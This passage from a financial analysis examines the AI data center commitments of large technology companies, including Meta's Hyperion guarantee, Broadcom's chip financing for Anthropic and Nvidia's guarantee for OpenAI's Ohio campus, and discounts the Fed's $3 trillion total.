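Nearly all of Nvidia's supply commitments are for AI. Nvidia says they are for its data center systems, and in the quarter that ended in October, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. But these commitments are the cost of goods that Nvidia plans to sell, and the cloud companies that buy the finished systems may have counted the same demand in their own commitments.

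Alphabet's figure is harder to classify because it includes licences for content, such as video for YouTube, which have little to do with building data centers. In its 2025 accounts, Alphabet put these licences at $7.7 billion at the end of the year. If the amount has not changed much since then, content is only about 1 percent of the $707.0 billion.

Alphabet's energy contracts are for data centers, but the company does not give their total. Some run until 2054, long after the chips now on order will have worn out, so they commit Alphabet to running data centers of some kind more than to AI. A "significant majority" of the $707.0 billion is for supply agreements, so energy and content together must be a fairly small part of it.

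The main uncertainty is how much of the supply agreements is for AI. They cover parts for what Alphabet calls technical infrastructure, which includes the servers and networks behind its search engine, YouTube and ordinary cloud storage as well as its AI models. A single server can do several of these jobs, and Google's search engine now uses AI to answer many queries, so even Alphabet might struggle to separate AI from other uses.

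Alphabet's recent spending suggests that AI accounts for much of the new equipment. Its capital expenditure doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 23 percent. If its older services need computing capacity roughly in line with revenue, they explain only a small part of the increase. This evidence is indirect, and Alphabet may also be replacing old equipment or paying more for the same parts.

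The $1.93 trillion is best described as commitments for data centers and the chips inside them, and most of that money is probably for AI. Calling all of it AI spending overstates the amount, because the total also includes content licences and general-purpose computing. The licences are too small to matter much, but general-purpose computing could be a considerable share, and outsiders cannot measure it from the totals the companies publish.

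## Guarantees of what a data center or a chip will be worth

Meta has guaranteed the value of a campus in Louisiana, and Broadcom has guaranteed the value of a set of AI chips. The two guarantees total $57 billion, about half of the $115 billion of guarantees that Cape Fear Advisors found. They are small next to the leases and purchase contracts, but their cost is harder to predict because it depends on the price of a used building or chip years from now, whereas a lease has an agreed rent.

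### How the payment works

Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor pays any shortfall of the asset's market value below the guaranteed value, up to a cap. For a guaranteed value *G*, a market value *V* and a cap *C*,

payment = min(*C*, max(0, *G* − *V*)).

Suppose a tenant guarantees that a data center will be worth $20 billion when the lease ends. If the building is then worth $12 billion, the tenant pays the $8 billion difference, or the guarantee's cap if that is lower.

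| Market value | Payment with a $20 billion cap | Payment with a $5 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| $4 billion | $16 billion | $5 billion |
| Nothing | $20 billion | $5 billion |

If the $12 billion outcome has a 10 percent chance, and the building otherwise keeps its guaranteed value, the expected cost with the $20 billion cap is 0.10 × $8 billion = $0.8 billion. A count of maximum payments, like the Fed's, includes the same guarantee at $20 billion, or 25 times as much. The tenant would owe that amount only if the building, its land and its grid connection were all worthless. However, the expected cost is a poor guide to how much cash the tenant might need, because in this example the tenant will pay either nothing or $8 billion.

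### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data center campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved it into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. According to Meta (2025), Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns the rest. They split about $27 billion in development costs in the same proportion, which covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, reimbursing part of what Meta had already spent.

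Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its money through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to own an asset and borrow against it. The vehicle raised more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by the site invest24. The bond manager PIMCO and other investors bought the bonds. Only the vehicle, not Meta, owes them the money.

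Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the development costs is $21.6 billion, and the vehicle raised about $8 billion more than that. Interest probably explains much of the difference, because the bonds accrue interest from the day of issue but Meta pays no rent until the buildings are ready in 2029. At 6 percent, interest on $27 billion would be about $1.6 billion a year.

Debt makes up more than 90 percent of the vehicle's funding, so a drop of about 10 percent in its assets' value would wipe out the equity. Van Nieuwerburgh warns more generally that moving assets into separately financed vehicles can raise the debt on those assets even while the technology company's reported debt stays low.

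Meta's lease alone would not have persuaded investors to lend so much. The first term is only four years, with options to extend. Meta committed about $12.3 billion for that term ($3.1 billion a year), less than half of what the vehicle borrowed. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If it ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must make up any shortfall in the value of the campus, up to a cap. Lichtenberg puts the total guaranteed value at $28 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

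Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, after one term, and the guaranteed value is still $28 billion. If the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $13 billion. That payment and the sale of the campus would together raise $28 billion, slightly more than the vehicle originally borrowed. Even if the campus were worthless, Meta's payment alone would cover the original borrowing. The bondholders' main risk is therefore that Meta itself cannot pay. The bonds' A+ credit rating, one step below Meta's own AA−, reflects this. Even so, the bonds initially paid 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt.

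The guarantee also makes it harder for Meta to leave if the campus loses value. If the campus is worth $28 billion or more, Meta can leave without paying anything. If it is worth $12 billion, leaving costs Meta $16 billion, which is more than five years' rent. In a slump, Meta might therefore keep a building it barely needs, and the four-year lease would in practice work much like a longer one.

### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

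A company normally has to consolidate a business it controls, which means adding all of that business's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. Majority ownership usually decides who has control, but US rules have a separate test for a variable interest entity, such as a business whose owners have put in too little equity to support it without outside help. The entity's primary beneficiary must consolidate it. This is the company that both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant.

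The Hyperion venture is a variable interest entity, and Meta decided that it is not the primary beneficiary, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Meta has a 20 percent stake and has given a guarantee larger than the cost of the buildings, so it could hardly argue that it has little to lose. Its position must therefore be that it lacks the power to direct the venture's main activities.

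There is a reasonable case that Meta controls the venture and a reasonable case that Blue Owl's funds do. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) points out that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta also manages the construction and the property, and its decision whether to renew its lease could determine how much the venture earns. But a hired manager does not have control if the owners can overrule it on the most important decisions. If Blue Owl's funds decide when to sell the campus, how to refinance it and whom to rent it to if Meta leaves, they may well have control. The answer depends on the voting rights in the venture's contracts and on which decisions most affect its results.

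Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, listed the decision as a key audit matter in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Auditors use such listings for especially difficult judgments, and a listing does not mean they found an error, though press coverage called this one a warning.

If Meta had consolidated both the venture and the borrowing vehicle, it would have added more than $27 billion of debt to its balance sheet, almost half as much as the $58.7 billion of its own bonds at the end of 2025. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* described the borrowing as debt that will never officially appear on technology companies' balance sheets. That is true of the bonds, but Meta will record a liability for the rent once the leases start in 2029.

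Meta may use the structure again. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute another $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished buildings, to an outside company that would develop data centers with Meta.

### When payment becomes "probable"

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment "not probable". US accounting rules define "probable" as likely to occur but don't give a percentage, and accountants commonly take it to mean a chance of at least about 70 percent. Meta would owe money on Hyperion only if it left and the campus was then worth less than the guaranteed value. If there were an 80 percent chance that Meta would leave, the chance of a shortfall after it left would have to be about 88 percent for the overall chance of payment to reach 70 percent.

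Together, this test and the "reasonably certain" rule for renewals can keep both the later rent and a payment under the guarantee off the balance sheet, although Meta will either renew and owe more rent or leave and face a possible payment. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will renew. That is too low for the later rent to count, but the chance that it leaves is only 40 percent, so a payment under the guarantee is not probable either. Moody's made this criticism in the study that Lichtenberg reported, noting that a company in this position "can avoid classifying both" as liabilities.

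Recording the full $28 billion would overstate the liability, because Meta would owe that much only if the campus became worthless. Recording the expected cost would be a better compromise. In the earlier example, a $0.8 billion liability would be more informative to investors than either zero or $20 billion. But the expected cost depends on the company's own estimate of what a data center will be worth many years from now, and few buildings of this size have ever been resold.

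US rules already require something similar for most guarantees of someone else's obligations. When a company signs one, it generally records a liability for the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an outsider would charge to take on the same risk. A tenant's guarantee of its own leased building is exempt. In *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*, Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) quotes an investor in Broadcom's bonds who was unsure how the company would account for its chip guarantee but expected it to record some liability. That liability would normally be far smaller than the maximum payment.

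### Broadcom's chip financing

Chips make worse collateral than buildings because they wear out much sooner, and a better chip can make them less valuable even before then. A lender that takes chips as security has to worry about both the borrower and the resale price of the chips. The company that designed the chips can take on some of this risk, and it has good reason to because the loan pays for purchases of its products.

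Broadcom helps Google design AI chips called tensor processing units, or TPUs. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, also uses them. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing program called the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The program aims to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI companies by the end of 2028. Apollo (2026) announced a first deal of $35 billion for more than one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic, but did not mention a guarantee from Broadcom.

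In this deal, a special purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, then uses the rent to repay its lenders. Wallstreetcn's June report on the deal, which drew on Bloomberg, broke down the vehicle's funding:

| Source of money | Amount | Cost | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 notes, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
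| B notes, repaid after the A notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |
| Equity from an Apollo business | $0.8 billion | None fixed | No |

If Anthropic misses its lease payments for a certain period, the vehicle sells the chips to repay the lenders. Broadcom pays only if the chips sell for less than the vehicle still owes on the A notes, in which case it covers the difference.

The guarantee made it easier to lend to Anthropic, whose finances few investors could examine. Zhang cites a *Financial Times* report that some bidders did not get the company's financial data before it applied to list its shares. Anthropic was not yet profitable and had never issued a corporate bond. Buyers of the A notes could rely mainly on Broadcom's credit instead. Zhang also reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary in March of giving such guarantees. He changed his mind partly because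 Nvidia was using similar financing to sell chips, and Broadcom risked falling behind.

### What the $29 billion covers

Broadcom's commitment is, in legal form, mainly a promise to cover Anthropic's lease payments, although press reports often describe it as a guarantee of the chips' resale value. In its quarterly report for the period to 3 May, Broadcom (2026) described a "backstop" of a customer's lease obligations over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The report did not name the customer, but Reuters identified the deal as Anthropic's in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*.

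The resale value of the chips still affects how much Broadcom would lose. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can arrange a sale of the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) to reduce what it owes. It can also take over the lease and use the racks or find another customer for them. For example, if Anthropic defaults with $20 billion still owed on the A notes and the chips sell for $12 billion, Broadcom pays $8 billion, as the tenant did in the data center example. But Broadcom's payment is triggered by Anthropic's default, which Broadcom doesn't control, whereas Meta can usually avoid paying by renewing its lease.

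The $29 billion is also a future peak. Broadcom signed the agreement on 8 June, and its exposure grows as the racks are installed and shrinks as Anthropic pays. The first racks were not due until the middle of the year, so on 30 June, the date of the Fed's chart, Broadcom's exposure was probably a small fraction of $29 billion. The cap is slightly below the $30 billion of A notes, perhaps because Anthropic will start paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive.

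A simplified version of the deal shows how the risk changes over five years. Suppose the vehicle buys all the chips at once for $35 billion and repays the $30 billion of A notes in equal yearly amounts. Assume also that the chips lose 35 percent of their value each year in a normal market and sell for half the normal price in a slump.

| Years after purchase | A notes outstanding | Normal chip value | Broadcom's payment on default, normal market | Broadcom's payment on default, slump |
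|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 billion | $22.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 2 | $18 billion | $14.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $9.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 4 | $6 billion | $6.2 billion | Nothing | $2.9 billion |
| 5 | Nothing | $4.1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

In a normal market, a default would cost Broadcom little, because the debt falls almost as fast as the value of the chips. In a slump, a default after one year would cost about ten times as much. Broadcom's risk is gone after five years, whereas Meta's guarantee on Hyperion will run until about 2045.

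### The comparison with a put option

A residual value guarantee has the same payoff as a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is then worth. The option's seller collects a fee at the start and loses money if the price falls. Meta and Broadcom gave such guarantees, but instead of a cash fee, Meta got a short lease and cheaper financing, and Broadcom got chip sales.

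This kind of option is risky to sell because the loss tends to come when the seller can least afford it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Hyperion would lose value, and Meta would be more likely to want to leave. Meta would probably also be earning less from AI than it had planned. Broadcom would be selling fewer new chips while paying for the fall in the price of old ones.

The objection also weakens Broadcom's protection, which is that it pays only if Anthropic defaults and the chips sell for too little. Suppose the chance of a default is 10 percent and the chance that the chips sell for too little is 30 percent. If the risks were unrelated, the chance of both would be 3 percent. But a collapse in demand for AI could cause both. If the chips sold for too little in 90 percent of the cases in which Anthropic defaulted, the chance of a payment would be 9 percent. An estimate based on normal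 chip prices would also understate the size of the payment.

Defenders of the guarantees reply that they make financing cheaper. The A2 notes pay 5.75 percent, while the B notes, which have no guarantee, pay 8.5 percent. On $24 billion of debt, that difference saves $660 million in the first year, or about $2 billion in total if the vehicle repays the notes evenly over five years. This is an upper estimate, because the B notes would pay a higher rate anyway for being repaid last. Lenders also accept the lower rate because Broadcom has taken on some of their risk, so the deal creates a real benefit only if Broadcom can carry that risk more cheaply than they can. It may be able to, because it knows the hardware and could find a new user for the chips more easily than an insurer could.

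Broadcom also earns a profit on the chips. Its chip division's operating profit was 61 percent of revenue in the quarter that ended in August. AI chips have a lower margin than the division's average, but even at 40 percent, $35 billion of sales would bring in $14 billion, more than the $12.6 billion loss in the table's worst case. Tan made a similar argument about the AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026): "It makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest in and enable these guys." But Broadcom would report the profit during the boom and the loss in a slump.

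The caps on the guarantees, which defenders also cite, are too high to limit the losses much. Meta's $28 billion cap is more than the whole development cost of the campus, and Broadcom's $29 billion cap is almost the full amount of the A notes. The steady repayment of the debt protects Broadcom better than its cap does, and the right to stay does the same for Meta.

In September, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, told analysts on a call that the company might provide "modest" guarantees where necessary and considered them low risk (transcript in StatementDog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). In June, the rating agency S&P had said the first guarantee would have a mildly negative effect on Broadcom's credit.

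The word "modest" became harder to defend in October, when banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to buy more Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. A new special purpose vehicle will own the equipment, and deliveries are expected to begin in 2027. According to KSL, Broadcom is giving "residual value support" to the senior lenders, who are providing about $43.5 billion. The companies have not disclosed how much of that debt the support covers. If it covers all of it, Broadcom's maximum exposure across the two deals adds up to $72.5 billion, more than the $59.6 billion that Broadcom itself owed in September. Its actual exposure should stay below that, since Anthropic will have repaid part of the first deal before all the equipment in the second arrives. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if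 it did several such deals in a short time.

The first deal paid for roughly one gigawatt of capacity, and Broadcom wants the program to finance more than 20. At $29 billion per gigawatt, guarantees on all 20 would total about $580 billion. Broadcom's exposure is unlikely to come near that, because the early guarantees will shrink as later ones start, and Thuener said the terms would vary from deal to deal. Its size will depend mainly on how soon lenders are willing to finance Anthropic and other AI companies without Broadcom's support.

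## Guarantees that another company will pay

A payment guarantee is a promise to pay if another company, usually a data center's tenant, fails to pay what it owes. The industry often calls it a credit backstop. A residual value guarantee, by contrast, pays out when an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. A company that has guaranteed a tenant's rent owes nothing while the tenant keeps paying, even if the building loses half its value. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the guarantor may have to pay regardless of the building's value, at least until the landlord finds another tenant.

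Most tenants that need this support are AI developers and small cloud companies. Their sales may be growing fast, but few have the credit rating or record of profits that lenders want from a company signing a 15- or 20-year lease.

### What a guarantor's credit is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion to build a data center for such a tenant. Lenders think there is a 20 percent chance that the tenant will default during the life of the loan. If it does, they expect to recover 60 percent of their money from a new tenant or a sale. Their expected loss is

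0.20 × 0.40 × $10 billion = $0.8 billion.

Now a large technology company guarantees the rent in full. The lenders lose money only if the tenant defaults and the guarantor also fails to pay. If the guarantor fails to pay in 5 percent of tenant defaults, the expected loss falls to $40 million. The developer can then borrow at close to the guarantor's interest rate. Cutting the rate from 8.5 to 6 percent would save the developer $250 million in the first year, and it could pass some of that on to the tenant as lower rent.

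The guarantor's shareholders now bear the other $760 million of expected losses. As with Broadcom's chip financing, they may still gain overall if the guarantor can find a new user more easily than the lenders could, or if the deal helps the guarantor sell its chips.

Without a guarantee, the developer may also be unable to get the loan at all. Many insurers and pension funds hold mainly investment-grade debt, and few would lend billions of dollars against rent owed by an unrated start-up.

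### The rules for recording a guarantee

The US accounting standard for guarantees, ASC 460, dates from 2002, the year after Enron collapsed. Under it, a guarantor takes on two obligations at signing: to stand ready to pay throughout the guarantee's life, and to pay if the tenant defaults.

The guarantor generally records the first obligation at fair value when it signs, which would be at least $0.8 billion in the example. It then reduces this liability as the years pass without a default.

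The guarantor records the second obligation only when a default becomes probable and it can estimate the cost. If the tenant in the example were close to bankruptcy and the guarantor expected to pay $4 billion, it would have to raise its liability to $4 billion. The tenant's finances could therefore worsen for years with little effect on the guarantor's accounts, and the liability could then grow fivefold in one quarter. A stricter rule applies to loan guarantees. The guarantor must record the losses it expects over the whole term, even when default is unlikely. Whether that rule also covers a rent guarantee can depend on the type of lease.

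Some guarantees fall under the rules for derivatives instead. Nvidia applies these rules to its guarantees of up to $3.5 billion on the leases of smaller AI cloud companies. It re-estimates the guarantees' fair value each quarter and includes any gain or loss in its profit. In July 2026 it considered that value insignificant. The cloud companies had placed $712 million, about a fifth of the maximum, in an escrow account that Nvidia can draw on if they default. The maximum also falls as they pay their rent over five to seven years.

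A guarantor must disclose the most it could have to pay, even if it thinks it is very unlikely to pay anything. It may not discount that amount or subtract what it might recover. Outsiders can therefore add up the maximum payments fairly easily, but they rarely have the information to estimate how much guarantors are likely to pay.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The largest guarantee that any of the seven companies has disclosed is for PORTS-Pike, a data center campus on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). SB Energy will own and run the data centers and lease them for 20 years to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and an investor in SB Energy.

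On 17 August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations under the leases. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing load, and Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. It applies only to defined portions of the rent and power payments for "land, power and shell", the industry's term for the site, its electricity and the buildings without chips. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia (2026) also announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

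OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade credit rating, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), so SB Energy needs another company's credit to borrow against. State of AI described Nvidia's guarantee as a substitute credit rating because Nvidia's obligations end early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory rating. Lenders would then have to rely on OpenAI alone, and its credit might still be much weaker than Nvidia's.

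#### After a missed payment

OpenAI triggers the guarantee if it becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or if it misses a payment and fails to make it up in the time allowed. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it cannot, try to sell the site. Nvidia then pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy has recovered. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or put off the decision for up to a year while it covers some of the project's costs.

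If the guaranteed value of the leases in force were $60 billion, the results might look like this:

| Event | SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| The campus loses half its value, but OpenAI pays its rent | Nothing to recover | Nothing |
| OpenAI defaults, and a new tenant pays the same rent | $60 billion | Nothing |
| OpenAI defaults, and a new tenant pays a quarter less | $45 billion | $15 billion |
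| OpenAI defaults, and the campus sells for $20 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |

Nvidia called the contracts residual value guaranties in its filing, and press accounts disagreed about what they cover. Dina concluded that Nvidia was backing the buildings and not the rent, while State of AI reported the reverse in its headline. Judged by what triggers payment, the contracts are payment guarantees, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. The amount it pays depends on what the campus is worth to the next user.

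OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. State of AI objected that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent, when it could not be expected to pay Nvidia either. That is largely right if OpenAI is insolvent, since Nvidia would have to claim alongside other creditors and might recover little. The promise is worth more if OpenAI is solvent but no longer wants the campus, because it would still have to reimburse Nvidia.

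Whether anyone would take the site matters more. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that other labs, cloud companies or businesses could replace OpenAI because almost any AI company can use Nvidia's systems. That is plausible at present. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the growth of the leading AI labs was "limited by compute" and not by demand (Fortune, 2026). State of AI replied that the market would look very different if OpenAI had just gone bankrupt, and that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts.

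Nvidia's loss depends heavily on why OpenAI fails. If OpenAI loses its customers to rival labs, those rivals will need more computing capacity and may want the campus. If customers are buying less AI from everyone, Nvidia could pay most of the guaranteed value. The August filing didn't include a schedule of guaranteed minimum values, which would be more useful than the $105 billion cap for estimating the loss in either case.

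#### How the exposure rises and falls

Nvidia cannot yet owe anything under the Ohio guarantees, because each one generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to be finished in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The amount it could owe then rises as more phases open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia has not given a timetable for all nine phases, but a simplified example shows the pattern. In it, the phases are equal in size and one opens every four months. The cover for each phase starts at a ninth of $105 billion and falls evenly to zero over 20 years.

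| Time since the first lease began | Phases opened | Nvidia's maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $11.7 billion |
| 1 year | 4 | $45.5 billion |
| 2 years 8 months | 9 | $98.0 billion |
| 10 years | 9 | $59.5 billion |
| 20 years | 9 (the first lease has ended) | $7.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the exposure peaks around 2031 and never quite reaches the cap. The delay also leaves a gap in the lenders' protection. If OpenAI failed in 2027, SB Energy would have a half-built campus, no tenant and, generally, no guarantee in force.

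#### From $250 billion to $105 billion

Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). State of AI, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Nvidia limited the guarantee to the project's first phase after investors objected to the risk.

The reduction is smaller per gigawatt. If the $250 billion was for all eight gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion a gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion in the final deal. Most of the cut would then come from covering a smaller part of the campus. Using the option for the remaining 3.8 gigawatts on the same terms would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

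Nvidia's other guarantees have grown too. With its November results, the company reported a maximum exposure of $118 billion under all its guarantees, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for $105 billion, so the rest had risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence about the risk in Ohio, because no lease has begun there.

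### Alphabet's backstops

In mid-2026, before the Ohio deal, Alphabet was the largest guarantor of the seven. Cape Fear Advisors found $51.4 billion of guarantees in Alphabet's accounts, including $43.8 billion for what the company calls "credit backstops" to data center variable interest entities. Meta's Hyperion venture is also an entity of this type.

Alphabet's subsidiary Google announced several such deals in 2025. The tenant was Fluidstack, a small AI cloud company, and the developers were bitcoin miners that had land and large grid connections but weak credit. Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, whose campus is in New York State, and $1.4 billion of those to Cipher Mining in Texas. In return, it received rights to shares in both developers. Google also agreed to back Fluidstack's lease at a campus that Hut 8 is developing in Louisiana, where Anthropic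 is to use the computing capacity.

The TeraWulf and Cipher backstops total $4.6 billion. Even if both are still outstanding in full, they make up only about a tenth of the $43.8 billion, so most of that amount must come from other deals.

Google may be better placed than most guarantors to limit its losses. It rents a great deal of data center space itself, and if Fluidstack defaulted, it might be able to fill the buildings with its own servers. It would probably want to do that only if it was short of space, and in a slump it could already have too much.

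### The share of guarantees in the $3 trillion

Cape Fear Advisors counted $115 billion in guarantees as of mid-2026, about 4 percent of its $3.18 trillion total. The count included $51.4 billion from Alphabet, $29 billion from Broadcom, $28 billion from Meta, $3.5 billion from Nvidia and $3.3 billion from Oracle. Adding the Ohio guarantee raises the amount to $220 billion and the share to about 7 percent.

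Both percentages depend on what counts as a guarantee for another company. Meta's $28 billion guarantee covers the value of a campus that Meta itself will rent. Without it, the shares are just under 3 percent at mid-2026 and just under 6 percent with Ohio included. Cape Fear Advisors also noted that leaving out Alphabet's $43.8 billion of backstops would reduce the mid-2026 share to about 2.3 percent. That seems too low if Alphabet must pay when a tenant or developer defaults, as the word "backstop" suggests.

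The Fed did not say whether it counted the Ohio guarantee. Nvidia signed it seven weeks after 30 June, the last date on the Fed's chart, though Lichtenberg notes that the November report used data up to 28 October. The amounts are weak evidence that the Fed left it out. Cape Fear Advisors' figure for contracts and guarantees without Ohio was about $25 billion below its reading of the chart, and adding Ohio would put the figure about $80 billion above that reading. However, the Fed may have counted the purchase contracts differently.

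Some contracts also support weaker companies without taking the legal form of a guarantee. By July, Nvidia had signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. The leases should begin between early 2027 and January 2029 (its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years), and Nvidia must pay the rent if nobody takes them over. It had also promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from AI cloud companies if they could not sell it to others. Nvidia lists neither amount among its guarantees, but both commitments help companies with weaker credit than Nvidia's get data centers built. Including them would raise the mid-2026 share from about 4 percent to a little over 5 percent.

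### Why lenders care about a few percent

Most of the $3 trillion consists of the seven companies' own leases and orders. Microsoft, for example, gets the use of a data center in return for its rent. A guarantor pays only if another company fails to pay, and it may get nothing in return except a campus that nobody else wants. A guarantee is therefore much less likely to fall due than rent of the same amount, but if it does, much more of the payment is likely to be a loss.

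The guarantee may be the main reason the loan is safe for the developer's lenders. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that these arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the guarantors. If lenders began to doubt the credit of Alphabet, Broadcom or Nvidia, the bonds of every project that company supports could fall in price together, even if all the tenants were still paying rent.

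As Cape Fear Advisors rightly points out, the guarantees cost nothing unless a tenant, developer or AI lab outside the seven fails. But much of the exposure comes from a few such companies. OpenAI's leases account for $105 billion of Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees, and Anthropic's account for all of Broadcom's $29 billion. A lender to several guaranteed projects may therefore be less diversified than the number of projects suggests.

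The amounts have also grown so quickly that past figures are of little use. Nvidia's first guarantee of this kind, disclosed in late 2025, had a cap of $860 million. A year after that guarantee, the maximum was more than 130 times as large. As recently as six days before the Ohio deal, a Morgan Stanley analyst told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly to a couple of small cloud companies.

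## What the $3 trillion total measures

The Fed's total is the sum of rent for unfinished buildings, orders for undelivered goods, and the most that guarantors could have to pay. Barr called it the "potential maximum nominal value" of these obligations. The qualifiers "potential," "maximum," and "nominal" each fit some parts of the total better than others.

### Barr's wording

"Potential" means that something else must happen before any money is due. The developer must hand over a leased building, and the supplier must deliver an order. The parties to these contracts expect this, so most of the rent and purchase payments will probably fall due. A guarantor pays only after a default or a fall in value, which it does not expect.

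"Maximum" is accurate for the guarantees, most of which have caps, but misleading for the leases and purchase contracts, which make up about 96 percent of the total. Alphabet, for example, reports only the minimum it must buy under contracts with variable terms. Lease totals leave out renewal periods that are not reasonably certain and generally leave out variable charges such as electricity and maintenance. Morgan Stanley research summarised by Zhao put variable charges at about 30 percent of Alphabet's lease costs, 25 percent of Meta's and more than 10 percent of Amazon's. If Meta's leases that have not yet started have the same mix, Meta will pay about $116 billion in variable charges on top of $347 billion in fixed rent, which includes the leases it signed in July. The seven companies could therefore pay more than $3 trillion under contracts they have already signed.

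"Nominal" means the Fed added up the face value of payments due over several decades. According to Cape Fear Advisors, both the November report and a footnote to Barr's speech warn that the figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable with on-balance-sheet debt".

A balance sheet shows what a borrower owes today, without the interest it will pay later. Suppose a company sells a $100 billion bond that pays 5 percent a year for 15 years. It records a debt of $100 billion, although it will pay investors $175 billion in all. The Fed's method counts every dollar of rent in a lease, including the part that gives the landlord a return for financing the building. Measured that way, the bond would count as $175 billion.

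Barr also called the commitments "off-balance-sheet liabilities", but most of them are not yet liabilities in the accounting sense. The phrase probably contributed to some of the headlines about hidden debt.

### The total after discounting

The 15-year lease in the earlier example had $150 billion of payments. Discounted at 5 percent, those payments were worth about $94 billion at signing, or 63 percent of their face value. Applying the same ratio to the roughly $1.0 trillion of unstarted leases on the Fed's chart gives a present value of about $630 billion.

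This calculation is only illustrative, because most of the companies don't publish a payment schedule for these leases. The result would be about $565 billion if all the leases ran for 20 years, about $785 billion if they all ran for five years, and about $530 billion with 15-year leases and a 7 percent interest rate.

Discounting reduces the value of the purchase contracts much less, because most of the payments are due sooner. Nvidia is scheduled to pay nearly all of its $279 billion in supply commitments before early 2029, and discounted at 5 percent, the payments are worth about 95 percent of face value. If Alphabet pays its $707 billion evenly until the end of 2030, the present value is about 90 percent of face value. The table applies the lower ratio to all the purchase contracts in Cape Fear Advisors' count.

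| Type of commitment | Face value | Share left after discounting | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14 trillion | 63 percent | $0.72 trillion |
| Purchase contracts | $1.93 trillion | 90 percent | $1.73 trillion |
| Both | $3.07 trillion | 80 percent | $2.45 trillion |

The table leaves out the $115 billion of guarantees, because their value depends mainly on how likely each payment is.

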